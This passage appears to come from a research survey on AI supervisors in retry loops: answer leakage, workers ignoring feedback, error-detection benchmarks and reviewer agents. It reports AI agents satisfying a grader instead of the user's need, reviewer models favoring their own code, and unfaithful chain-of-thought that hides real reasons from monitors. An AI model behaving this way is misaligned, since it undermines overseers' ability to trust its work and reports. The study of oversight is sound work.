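The most informative feedback supplies the correction. A supervisor that works out the correction from the trace or its own knowledge has contributed to the result, but one that copies it from an answer key has leaked the answer, and the score then doesn't predict how the loop would do on a new problem.

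In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave their critic, GPT-4.1 mini, the correct answer and, for some benchmarks, a full solution. The critic told the worker which step was wrong and how to proceed, for up to ten rounds. On AIME, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with this feedback, 26.7 points more than with failure notices. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. Two other Llama models gained 26.7 and 33.3 points on AIME and 6.6 and 13.1 on GPQA. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gains there amount to eight to ten problems each.

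A filter removed the final answer from the feedback whenever it matched the answer key exactly, but left the intermediate steps in. On a competition problem, if a critic reveals the right equation and its simplified form, the worker may only have to do the last line of arithmetic. The experiment shows that workers can use a good partial solution, but it doesn't show that a supervisor without the solution could write one.

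A critic can give bad advice even when it has the solution. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models given the reference solution still had trouble locating mistakes in students' work.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example of leakage. Agents attempted 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, using ordinary programs on a simulated desktop. After a failure, the agent received either a failure notice or a few sentences from a simulated user who knew what the automatic grader would check, and it could retry up to five times. In a separate condition with no retries, the researchers rewrote the instructions to make the grader's requirements explicit. The table shows average success rates.

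| Worker | Original instructions, one attempt | Clearer instructions, one attempt | Retries with failure notices | Retries with targeted feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

Targeted feedback beat failure notices by 4 to 10 points. But for GPT-5, a single attempt with clearer instructions also beat up to five retries with failure notices, and for Claude it did about as well as those retries. Kimi gained much less from clearer instructions than from either kind of retry.

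Examples from the paper show how much the feedback could vary. One agent had to add a "note" to a slide and added a comment instead. The simulated user explained that it meant speaker notes, which is a fair clarification. Another agent had to make Times New Roman the default font but changed only the open document. The feedback explained that the user wanted a global setting, but it also named the configuration file and the menu option.

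In the third example, the agent was told to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". It turned off screen dimming, which seems to be what the instruction meant, but the grader checked a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive. The feedback named that setting and gave the required value, 0, and the agent entered it. The score improved because the agent learned what the grader checked, and it's doubtful that the change helped the user.

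Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues checked the clearer instructions for leakage. They reviewed cases where success rates shifted sharply and corrected 25 instructions, including five that made the task trivial. One of those five gave the web address that the grader checked for. The rules for retry feedback prohibited step-by-step instructions but encouraged the simulated user to state any mismatch between the actual result and the grader's expected result.

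Programming tests can also leak answers. Yen and colleagues showed their workers failed tests that included expected outputs and came from the same hidden tests that decided success. In 15 of the original 100 tasks, the tests called a function whose name appeared nowhere in the prompt, so a worker could pass only by guessing the name or reading it in the feedback. A gain from feedback on such a task mostly reflects how badly the prompt described it. The researchers excluded these tasks from the scores above, but acknowledge that other defects may remain.

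Whether information counts as leakage depends on who would have it in practice. Feedback based on a test suite or a grading rubric can be legitimate, because a programmer's test suite is available before the program is finished and a client may well give a supervisor a rubric. The designer should still check whether giving the worker the same information at the start would work just as well, and test the finished program on cases that the feedback never revealed.

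The Reasoning Jury's explanations pass this test better than most. Its panel worked without the answer key, so any corrections came from the members' own reasoning. But a panel able to correct a solution might also be able to solve the problem, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare the retries with letting a panel member answer directly.

### When the worker doesn't use the feedback

Good feedback doesn't help if the worker ignores it or can't act on it. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues estimated they would reach if they used all the feedback correctly. On GPQA the shortfall was 3 to 8 points. The workers were models from 2024 and early 2025, including Claude 3.7, and newer models may do better.

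Another model, o4-mini, classified the problems that Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten rounds. Depending on the benchmark and version, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to the worker's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. Some of these percentages must be based on very few problems, though. For example, the 85.7% to 14.3% split on GPQA matches six problems out of seven.

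Jiang and colleagues call this "feedback resistance", but the term includes cases where the model can't apply the feedback, as well as cases where it could but doesn't. One of their tasks was multiplication under unfamiliar rules based on hexadecimal notation, and no model scored above 20% after ten attempts. A worker that can't do the arithmetic won't succeed just because the critic has identified the wrong step.

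Multiple-choice questions provide better evidence of stubbornness. With four options, a worker that avoided its earlier answers would be right by the fourth attempt. Instead, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told they were wrong. Jiang and colleagues found no consistent link between this behavior and the worker's confidence, the number of reasoning steps, or the familiarity of the subject. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

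A program that keeps track of rejected answers can partly make up for a worker that doesn't use failure notices well. Jiang and colleagues had the model generate 25 answers in each round, discarded any it had already tried, and picked one of the rest at random. This gave higher accuracy than raising the randomness alone, on both multiple-choice and other questions, although accuracy still fell short of the estimated ceiling.

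Workers also differ widely in how well they use the same feedback. On HumanEval Pro, the best and worst of the four models in Yen and colleagues' study were 11 points apart when they made independent attempts and 52 points apart when they were shown the failed tests. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted an identical program in 48% of its coding revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6%, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. On one of the defective tasks, Qwen correctly identified the mismatched function name as a copying error in the prompt but kept the old name. Sonnet renamed the function and passed on its second attempt.

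A worker that solves many problems alone may therefore still be a poor choice for a retry loop. Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, the gain from four more independent attempts had almost no correlation with the gain from four attempts with feedback (−0.08, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.31). This is weak evidence that the two gains are unrelated, because 11 of the combinations gained nothing from independent attempts. A worker that Yen and colleagues chose using ten HumanEval Pro tasks and three attempts with feedback solved 96.8% of new tasks in a feedback loop. A worker chosen using five independent attempts solved 70.8%, and choosing it cost more.

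Yen and colleagues also audited 842 revisions across programming, instruction-following and domain-reasoning tasks. For each revision, Claude Opus 5.5 listed the changes that the feedback requested and judged whether the worker had made them. The worker made none of the requested changes in 186 revisions (22%), some in 289 (34%) and all in 367 (44%). These labels are a model's judgments, and three of the workers were also Claude models. A second model assigned the same category to 80% of a sample of revisions, with the lowest agreement on domain-reasoning tasks.

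Revisions that made none of the requested changes almost never succeeded. Some changed a great deal without addressing the fault. GPT-5.2, playing the side-job adviser, kept answering the off-topic question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. Each revision recommended a different painting job, such as live event painting, pet portraits or commissions, and it failed the same requirement five times. With the same kind of feedback, Gemini 3 Flash added the required refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

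Even revisions that addressed everything in the feedback often failed, because they broke a requirement that an earlier attempt had met. This happened mostly on tasks with many requirements. In one, GPT-5.2 had to review material for a podcast under 18 requirements. It failed four on its first attempt, then three, two and one on the next three. Its fifth attempt fixed the last failure, a missed warning about generalisations, but also proposed rewrites of content it should have left alone. This broke another requirement, which it had failed in the first two attempts and met in the next two. Opus 4.7 also broke requirements on this task, but passed on its fourth attempt.

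Even when each requirement is unlikely to break, the chance that at least one breaks can be much higher. In the domain-reasoning experiment, about 2% of the requirements that passed at first failed in the best later attempt. If 17 requirements each had an independent 2% chance of breaking, at least one would break 29% of the time. A critique that lists only the current failures does little to keep the worker from breaking requirements that already pass.

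The worker may also need its earlier text to revise it safely. When Yen and colleagues replaced previous attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on medical questions, 7.2 on research reports and 6.1 on domain-reasoning tasks. It barely changed on programming or instruction-following tasks. Unlike Li and Li's failed proofs, a long report with one missing requirement is mostly worth keeping.

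## Tests of whether a supervisor can find the mistake in a trace

A supervisor has to find a mistake before it can describe it. In many of the experiments so far, it had help from failed tests, an answer key or the grading criteria. Error-finding benchmarks test whether a model can find mistakes without that help. Human experts mark the wrong steps in a set of traces, the model looks for errors in the same traces without seeing those marks, and the researchers measure how closely its findings match the experts'.

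### Precision, recall and balanced F1

Suppose a solution has ten steps, four of them wrong, and a supervisor flags three steps, two wrong and one right. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, here 2 out of 3, or 67%. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the supervisor flags, 2 out of 4, or 50%. Specificity is the share of right steps that it leaves alone, 5 out of 6, or 83%. Recall is the s of the one-round formula and specificity is 1 − f, both counted over steps instead of whole answers.

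Plain accuracy hides the most common failing. A supervisor that approves every step of this solution is right 60% of the time and finds nothing. The benchmarks below therefore use balanced F1, which is low whenever either recall or specificity is low:

$$\text{balanced F1}=\frac{2\times\text{recall}\times\text{specificity}}{\text{recall}+\text{specificity}}.$$

On a scale of 0 to 100, the supervisor in the example scores 62.5. Approving everything scores 0, and flagging steps by coin toss scores 50. (The ordinary F1 score uses precision where this one uses specificity.)

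Precision also depends on how common failures are. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) presents an alarm for failed agent runs, set to go off on 10% of successful runs. A quarter of its alarms are correct if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are correct if 1% fail.

### Wrong steps in mathematical solutions

ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether models can find the first wrong step in solutions to problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions, most of which have a single final answer. High scores on it were a poor guide to performance on harder problems. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same task with recent olympiad problems, most of which require proofs. A 72-billion-parameter model trained specifically to score reasoning steps fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3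 on these problems, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

Hard2Verify contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Annotators, most with graduate training in mathematics, spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and found 780 wrong. They counted a step as wrong if it used a theorem without justifying it or relied on an earlier mistake. The 780 wrong steps therefore contain far fewer than 780 separate mistakes, and a supervisor that misses the first error in a proof will often miss the later steps that depend on it.

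The table shows balanced F1 for three versions of the task. In the first column, the supervisor only has to decide whether a solution contains any mistake.

| Supervisor | Any mistake in the solution | Each step right or wrong | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
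| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2 | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Good supervisors were much better at detecting that a trace contained a mistake than at locating the first one, the same weakness Tyen and colleagues found in GPT-4. Part of this gap came from how Pandit and colleagues posed the task. When they had the supervisor judge every step and took the first one it rejected, GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8, but several weaker models did worse.

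The lowest-scoring supervisors in the table failed by approving almost every step. As scores fall across the models in the study, the share of correct steps accepted rises towards 100% and the share of wrong steps caught drops towards zero.

Wang and colleagues ran newer models on the same 200 solutions in 2026. On the step-by-step task, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. About 82% of the steps Opus flagged were in fact wrong, but its recall was 62.5%, so it missed roughly 290 of the 780 wrong steps.

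Some of those misses may come from the instructions. Wang and colleagues told each model to rate its own criticisms for specificity and discard the vaguer ones, which probably removes some real faults that the model detects but can't describe precisely. GPT-5.4 scored only 1.4 points lower than it did with the benchmark's simpler prompt, but the drop may have been larger for other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 with the simpler prompt, and its successor seems unlikely to be 14 points worse at the task, as its score here would suggest.

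All these scores are for finished proofs. DeltaBench's 1,236 long chains of thought in science, coding and general reasoning are closer to what a supervisor in a retry loop reads, and the benchmark is much harder. GPT-5.4 scored 61.8 on it and Opus 4.6 scored 58.4, not far above chance. A chain of thought contains guesses and false starts that the worker may later drop, so part of the difficulty may be deciding which steps count as mistakes.

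### Reading the trace more than once

Using several readers is an easy way to catch more mistakes. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, independently list the faults in each solution. The same model then moderated a discussion among them. The moderator saw only the conversation, not the problem or the solution. It chose which copy spoke next and asked it to defend or give up a specific claim, and that copy could reread the solution before replying. The discussion ended when a full round produced no new arguments or when all the copies agreed. The moderator then kept the faults that a majority had endorsed or that no copy had disputed.

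The best of the three separate readings scored 69.3 on Hard2Verify, and the panel scored 82.3, close to the score of GPT-5.4 alone. The panel's readings of all 200 solutions cost $12.35, compared with $79.13 for a single reading by Opus 4.6. Using a panel of three copies of Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model, raised the score from 60.7 to 72.5. The weaker model gained about as much from a panel but still scored about 10 points below the first panel.

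The 13-point gain probably overstates the panel's benefit. A single gpt-oss-120b scored 74.6 with the simpler prompt in Pandit's study, and the panel's gain over that score is about 8 points.

The discussion itself seems to have contributed little of the gain. Pooling every fault that any reader had listed captured most of the improvement, and discussion beat pooling in four of six panels and lost in the other two. Majority voting did badly, with recall between 38% and 63%, because two readers who noticed the same error often attached it to different steps. Pandit and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote among up to 16 quick readings by gpt-oss-20b was barely better than a single reading, although letting that model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9.

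Pooling raises recall but also produces more false alarms. It is worthwhile when the worker seldom changes a right answer to a wrong one, as with Nemotron in the AIME experiment, but not when the worker revises too readily, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Codenames. It also helps little when one reader is already much better than the rest. Adding four other models to GPT-5.4 raised its score from 83.9 to 84.4.

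### The decisive step in an agent's run

An agent's run is harder to grade than a proof because a wrong action may be harmless, or may matter only twenty steps later. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and people labeled each run with the agent at fault and the decisive step. The original paper reported finding the decisive step in 25.5% of runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other.

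Newer models do better. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 126 of these runs, and each model named one step per run as the mistake. GPT-5.5 was right 45.2% of the time, compared with 11.9% for random guesses. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right between 45.2% and 50.0% of the time in repeated trials. These models all missed the labelled step in at least half of the runs, and they can't be ranked because the standard error with 126 runs is about 4 points.

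A supervisor that names the "wrong" step may still have found a real error, and a worker could use that feedback even though the benchmark counts it as a miss. In TRAIL, another collection of agent traces, 81% of the traces contain more than one marked error, and the average is four per trace.

A supervisor can also score well on a benchmark without reading the trace. Naagarajan and Streif collected failed runs by agents acting as customer-service staff for an airline and a shop. On three of their sets of runs, always picking the last step as the mistake was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, ahead of GPT-4o and every other method they tried. Most of these agents had failed by giving up. When an agent gives up without doing any damage, no step made failure unavoidable, so the labelling rule marks the step where it gave up, which is usually the last. By replaying runs, Naagarajan and Streif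 could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. On failures with a confirmed step, the accuracy of always picking the last step was close to that of guessing.

GPT-4o scored lower than the rule because it tended to name an early root cause, which would arguably make better feedback. A second judge, Mistral Small, matched the labels on 41% of one set of airline runs, and on 85% after Naagarajan and Streif told it that giving up counts as the decisive step. Most of its apparent errors on that set came from interpreting the label differently.

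The shortcut doesn't explain the results on Who&When, where the best such rule scores between 12% and 16%. It also fails when the score depends on whether a correction works. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

Judges in these benchmarks are told that the run failed, but a supervisor has to work that out for itself. Naagarajan and Streif also tested this, on 660 customer-service runs, of which 596 had failed. Mistral Small called 99% of the runs failures, which was usually correct but didn't help to pick out the successes. When they ranked the runs by the probability of failure that the model assigned, a randomly chosen failed run ranked above a randomly chosen success 43% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Ranking the runs by their number of steps gave 72%. They tested only one mid-sized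 model with one prompt, but they also cite a 2026 study of a newer version of the benchmark in which none of five judges got above 65% with any of five prompts.

The task is part of the cause. Success depends on what the agent left in the shop's database, and a successful conversation can end in the same polite hand-off to a human as a failed one. A supervisor without access to the database therefore lacks the most important evidence.

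### Planted mistakes

Human labels are slow to make and open to dispute, so some newer benchmarks use errors inserted on purpose. The largest, *Who&When Pro*, replays the first part of a successful run exactly, injects a fault at one step and lets the agent continue. *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports that *Who&When Pro* keeps only the runs in which the fault turned success into failure. This leaves 12,326 failed runs in which the step that caused the failure is known.

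However, planted errors can sometimes be detected from their wording alone. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier on the words of single steps, without access to the task or the other steps. It found the planted error in all 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, and in 95% of 3,276 runs by a second system. GPT-4.1, given the whole ALFAgent runs, found 58.8%. Many of these errors are recognizable as errors only in context. In one run, the agent decides that a book is ready to be put down, although an earlier step recorded that the book wasn't there. The classifier can't detect that contradiction from one step, so it must be responding to how the planted text is worded.

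A second clue in ALFAgent's runs was that the agent recorded no reasoning after the planted error. Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the labels scored at least 99.7%, but they lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error and left the error itself unchanged. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points.

AFTraj, another benchmark in the audit, contains both planted and natural errors. A classifier that reads one turn at a time found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Both scored 50.3% overall, but only because of the mix of planted and natural errors in the test set. The natural errors also came from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap between planted and natural scores. Even so, a supervisor's score on planted errors is weak evidence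 of how well it will find a worker's own mistakes.

The choice of score can also mislead. On Aegis, the judge has to name every agent at fault. Blaming all the agents every time scored 49.2% on a version of the F1 score that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only exactly right answers counted, blaming all the agents scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

### Judging open-ended work

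Some work requires a supervisor to judge the quality of an idea rather than find a wrong step. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs whose labels the researchers held with strong confidence. An individual researcher agrees with those labels an estimated 77% of the time.

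Claude Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about 5 points, so 60% is only just distinguishable from chance.

A supervisor of open-ended work can also be far too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with experts' verdicts. In a preliminary table, Llama 3.3 70B rejected 5% of the weak proposals and none of the sound ones. With a harsher prompt, it rejected 56% of the weak ones and 26% of the sound ones. The gap between the two rates grew from 5 points to 30, so the harsher prompt did more than lower the threshold for rejection. It also brought out some ability to tell the proposals apart that the model hadn't used under the first prompt. Llama 3.3 is an old model, but the TASTE results suggest that a better one wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

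### What the reasoning adds to the actions and the answer

Chen's supervisor reads the worker's reasoning, while Anthropic's grader is designed to see only the finished work. Xu and Gao compared these two kinds of reader on the same failures by giving three judges the ALFAgent runs with and without the agent's reasoning, keeping the rest of the record the same.

| Judge | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
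|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 15.1% |
| o3 | 56.3% | 10.6% |

All three lost more than 40 points. The loss was this large partly because the benchmark's planted errors show up mainly in the reasoning. Even the word classifier dropped from 100% to 21.2% without the reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning matters a great deal when it contains the mistake. It is much weaker evidence about mistakes like a wrong search query or a mistyped order number, which anyone can see in the actions.

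A fuller record also helps. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), the TraceElephant benchmark gives judges the agents' inputs and working context as well as their outputs, and reports improvements of up to 76.5% over outputs alone. Letting the judge act can help too. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that decides why software agents failed from text alone, by browsing the files, or by running code and tests. The best version could run code and agreed with human annotators at 0.833, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.929. The benefit of running code depended on the model, and weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's failures to the task.

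Reasoning can also contain a better option than the one the worker chose. Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, trained models to write down their current best answer whenever it changed. In one test, a grid world with hazards such as lava, the model had considered a safe move earlier in 80% of the cases where its reasoning ended in an unsafe one. A simple rule that chose the last safe move raised the success rate from 46% to 96%. Someone who saw only the final move could have rejected it but wouldn't have known about the safe alternative.

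In the same experiment, language models did poorly when asked to label each proposed move as safe or unsafe, which is a reason for caution about using one as the reader. The near-perfect judge was a set of rules built from training examples. However, the language models were at a disadvantage because they had to answer without reasoning first.

All of this assumes that the written reasoning is *faithful*, meaning it reflects what actually produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) argues that this often can't be taken for granted, even on ordinary prompts. It has a model check each step of a trace for obviously invalid deductions that make the answer easier to reach and that the worker never acknowledges. A careful supervisor can catch this kind of unfaithfulness because the invalid step is in the trace, but it can't catch a real reason that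 the worker never wrote down.

Cui and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. They forced models working on AIME problems to keep reasoning past the points where they would have stopped. One model, based on Qwen3-8B, never changed its answer when it did continue, and the other changed its answer 16% of the time. The added text may look like checking, but much of it had no effect on the answer, so a long stretch of apparent checking would give a supervisor little reason to trust the answer.

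The worker's internal state may also contain evidence of failure that doesn't appear in the trace. Naagarajan and Streif recorded the worker's activations, the numbers the network computes just before it acts, and measured how far they were from those in successful runs. The distance was greater for a failed run than for a successful one 79% of the time, compared with 55% for a similar measure based on the text. The text measure was crude, and a good reader might beat it. On failures with no visible tool error, the figure for activations was only 62%, so they aren't a reliable substitute for an outside check.

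### Fluent mistakes and shared blind spots

Pandit and colleagues examined mistakes that a fairly strong open supervisor, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, had approved. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only a single value, and the supervisor didn't mention the gap. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases, invoked a well-known theorem and dealt with only one case. Both passages read like competent mathematics, and their omissions are harder to notice than a plainly false statement. These are selected examples, but they fit the general pattern of supervisors approving too much.

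A supervisor that is the same model as the worker, or a close relative, might be especially easy to convince. The Hard2Verify results are ambiguous evidence for this. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the right steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also caught a smaller share of Gemini's mistakes than of any other model's, so at least part of the explanation must be that Gemini's mistakes are hard to spot. Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes were the easiest to catch for all three models.

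In another comparison, each model judged its own steps correctly more often than it had written correct ones, which Pandit and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. This is a low standard, because a supervisor that approves every step without checking agrees with the annotators on exactly the steps that are right, so its score equals the worker's.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, a panel of three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3, about the same as a panel of five different small and medium-sized models, which scored 80.8. Reading a solution three times would gain nothing if the copies always overlooked the same errors, so the panel's gain suggests that a single copy misses many errors by chance. Mixing models had no measurable advantage here, although the panels also differed in size and in how good their members were.

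Wrong steps that are still missed after several readings are harder to catch. The panel of five different smaller models still missed 23% of the wrong steps after discussion, and the strongest panel, which included GPT-5.4, missed 13%.

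## Experiments that intervene in agents at work

If a supervisor steps in during a run, the worker can correct a mistake before anything else depends on it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that this matters most on long tasks, where a single early mistake can make an agent fail because agents rarely catch or reverse it. But stepping in can also spoil work that was going well.

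### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested what happens when coding agents build on their own undetected mistakes. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is for a change the project's developers once made. The agent starts every request in a fresh conversation, working on the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests then check the new behavior and everything that should still work, but the agent never learns the result. A chain is complete if the final code passes all its hidden tests.

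The ten agents completed 51% of the chains on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. They complete about 95% of requests taken one at a time. A gap this large is expected even if failures are independent, because twenty requests with a 95% success rate would then all succeed only 36% of the time. Agents got through 39% of chains without any failure, and Cuadron and Gupta found that a constant failure rate per request explains that figure well. The low completion rate therefore doesn't show that one mistake causes others.

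Cuadron and Gupta provide better evidence with a controlled comparison. They took cases where a model had submitted wrong work and gave it the next request as if nothing had happened. They also gave the same model the same request on the developers' correct code. The table shows how often the model's work on that request failed the request's tests, excluding failures carried over from the earlier mistake.

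| Worker | After its own correct work | After its own undetected mistake | Same requests as in the previous column, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

Requests that follow a mistake are often harder anyway, which explains much of the gap between the first two columns for Fable and Astra. The mistake itself seems to add 9 to 19 points. Fable's difference of 8.7 points could be chance (95% interval −2.2 to 20.4), but the other two differences are too large for that. When the earlier requests had all passed, models did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers', with a gap of 3.6 points at most, so agent-written code was not in itself the problem.

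In one chain, an agent broke its own earlier work. In request 8, GPT-5.6 added two functions for attaching settings to a command. Request 9 was for a way to combine them. In its new conversation, the agent saw that the functions were "only just added in the latest commit", concluded that there was no earlier behavior to preserve, and redesigned them. The new feature worked, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed for the rest of the chain. An AI judge classified 44% of the chains' first failures as cases where the agent broke something that used to work.

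The agents' own tests were almost no help in identifying wrong submissions. Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but 8.3% of submissions that followed a passing run were wrong, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

### Asking another model to review the code

When the ten models reviewed their own and each other's code, their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cuadron and Gupta had collected 109 wrong implementations from each model and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them, and could run the code and write tests before deciding.

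| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted most of the wrong code, and the three GPT models rejected about half of the correct code. GPT-6 Astra caught the most mistakes, but it rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code. Opus 5.5 was the best at distinguishing correct code from wrong code, but it rejected wrong code only 15 percentage points more often.

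The reviews would be even less useful in practice, where most submissions are correct. If 8.6% of 1,000 submissions were wrong, Opus 5.5 would reject about 20 of the 86 wrong ones and 71 of the 914 correct ones. GPT-6 Astra would reject about 51 wrong ones and 534 correct ones.

The GPT models were much more lenient with their own code than with other models' code. Each accepted between 68% and 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected far less of their own correct code, so they seem to have favored their own work in general rather than had particular trouble spotting their own errors.

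These mistakes were also unusually hard to find, because the agents had already submitted the code as finished, often after it passed their own tests. Some may not have been mistakes. A second AI judge attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests in the main experiment to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. A reviewer who reads the request carefully would rightly accept code that failed for that reason. This limits how many of the supposed mistakes a reviewer could find, but it doesn't explain why the GPT models rejected so much correct code.

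### Telling the agent that its work failed

Cuadron and Gupta next used the hidden tests as a perfect supervisor. After a failed request, they told the agent that outside verification had failed, but not what was wrong, and gave it one repair round before the next request. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gains ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models the gain could be due to chance.

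A failure notice contains no critique, so the gain must come from the extra attempt, the knowledge that the work failed, or both. Cuadron and Gupta attribute it to the knowledge, because opening a fresh conversation on the broken code without the notice didn't help. However, in that control the agent moved on to the next request without being asked to revisit the failed one. A real blind retry would restore the code from before the failed request and give the agent the same request again. This might sometimes work. In one chain, Claude Fable 5 failed a request on its first attempt at the chain but passed it in five of its other seven attempts.

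Cuadron and Gupta also compared repeated notices with a message that named the failing tests. In this experiment, the agent stayed in the conversation where it had made the mistake. The table shows the share of mistakes repaired.

| Feedback | GPT-5.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure notice, one round | 30.0% | 31.1% |
| Failure notices, up to three rounds | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| Failure notices, up to four rounds | 47.6% | 52.6% |
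| Failure notices, up to eight rounds | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| Names of the failing tests, one round | 46.4% | 46.8% |

Naming the tests once helped about as much as three rounds of failure notices. Each round of notices after the fourth added at most 2.3 points. GPT-5.6 used a median of 16.5 model calls on mistakes it repaired and 78 on those it never repaired. The figures for Kimi were 19 and 73. A designer who can offer only failure notices would lose little by stopping after four rounds.

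Test names mattered even more when the repair began in a fresh conversation. Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes in one round with the names, 16.8% with one notice and 28.8% with up to four notices. GPT-6.1 repaired 37.1%, 12.6% and 14.4% under the same conditions. An agent without the earlier conversation has little information about where the mistake is, and a test name can point it to the right function.

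Sending agents notices throughout a chain also raised the share of chains in which they broke working behavior, by 3 to 9 percentage points. The repair rounds took place in fresh conversations and added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, depending on the model. Naming the failing tests led to more damage per round. Opus 5.5 broke a working test in 12.0% of its repair rounds with the names and 7.2% with the notice alone. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the difference to the model making more changes when it had the names.

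### False alarms in long tasks

To measure the harm from false alarms, Cuadron and Gupta had the supervisor reject every wrong submission and a random selection of correct ones. Two models attempted 100 chains at each false-alarm rate, keeping a single conversation throughout each chain. The table shows how many chains the models completed.

| Supervisor | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 49 |
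| Rejects no correct work | 60 | 64 |
| Rejects 10% of correct work | 58 | 64 |
| Rejects 30% of correct work | 46 | 61 |
| Rejects 50% of correct work | 47 | 53 |

After a false alarm, the agents usually changed something harmless and resubmitted, and they broke correct work less than 2% of the time. But at the 50% rate, a chain of 20 correct requests would have about ten false alarms. If each has a 1.5% chance of breaking something, the chance of at least one break is 14%. In the experiment, false alarms at that rate ended 10 of GPT-5.6's chains and 12 of Astra's. Responding to them also took about a third of all model calls.

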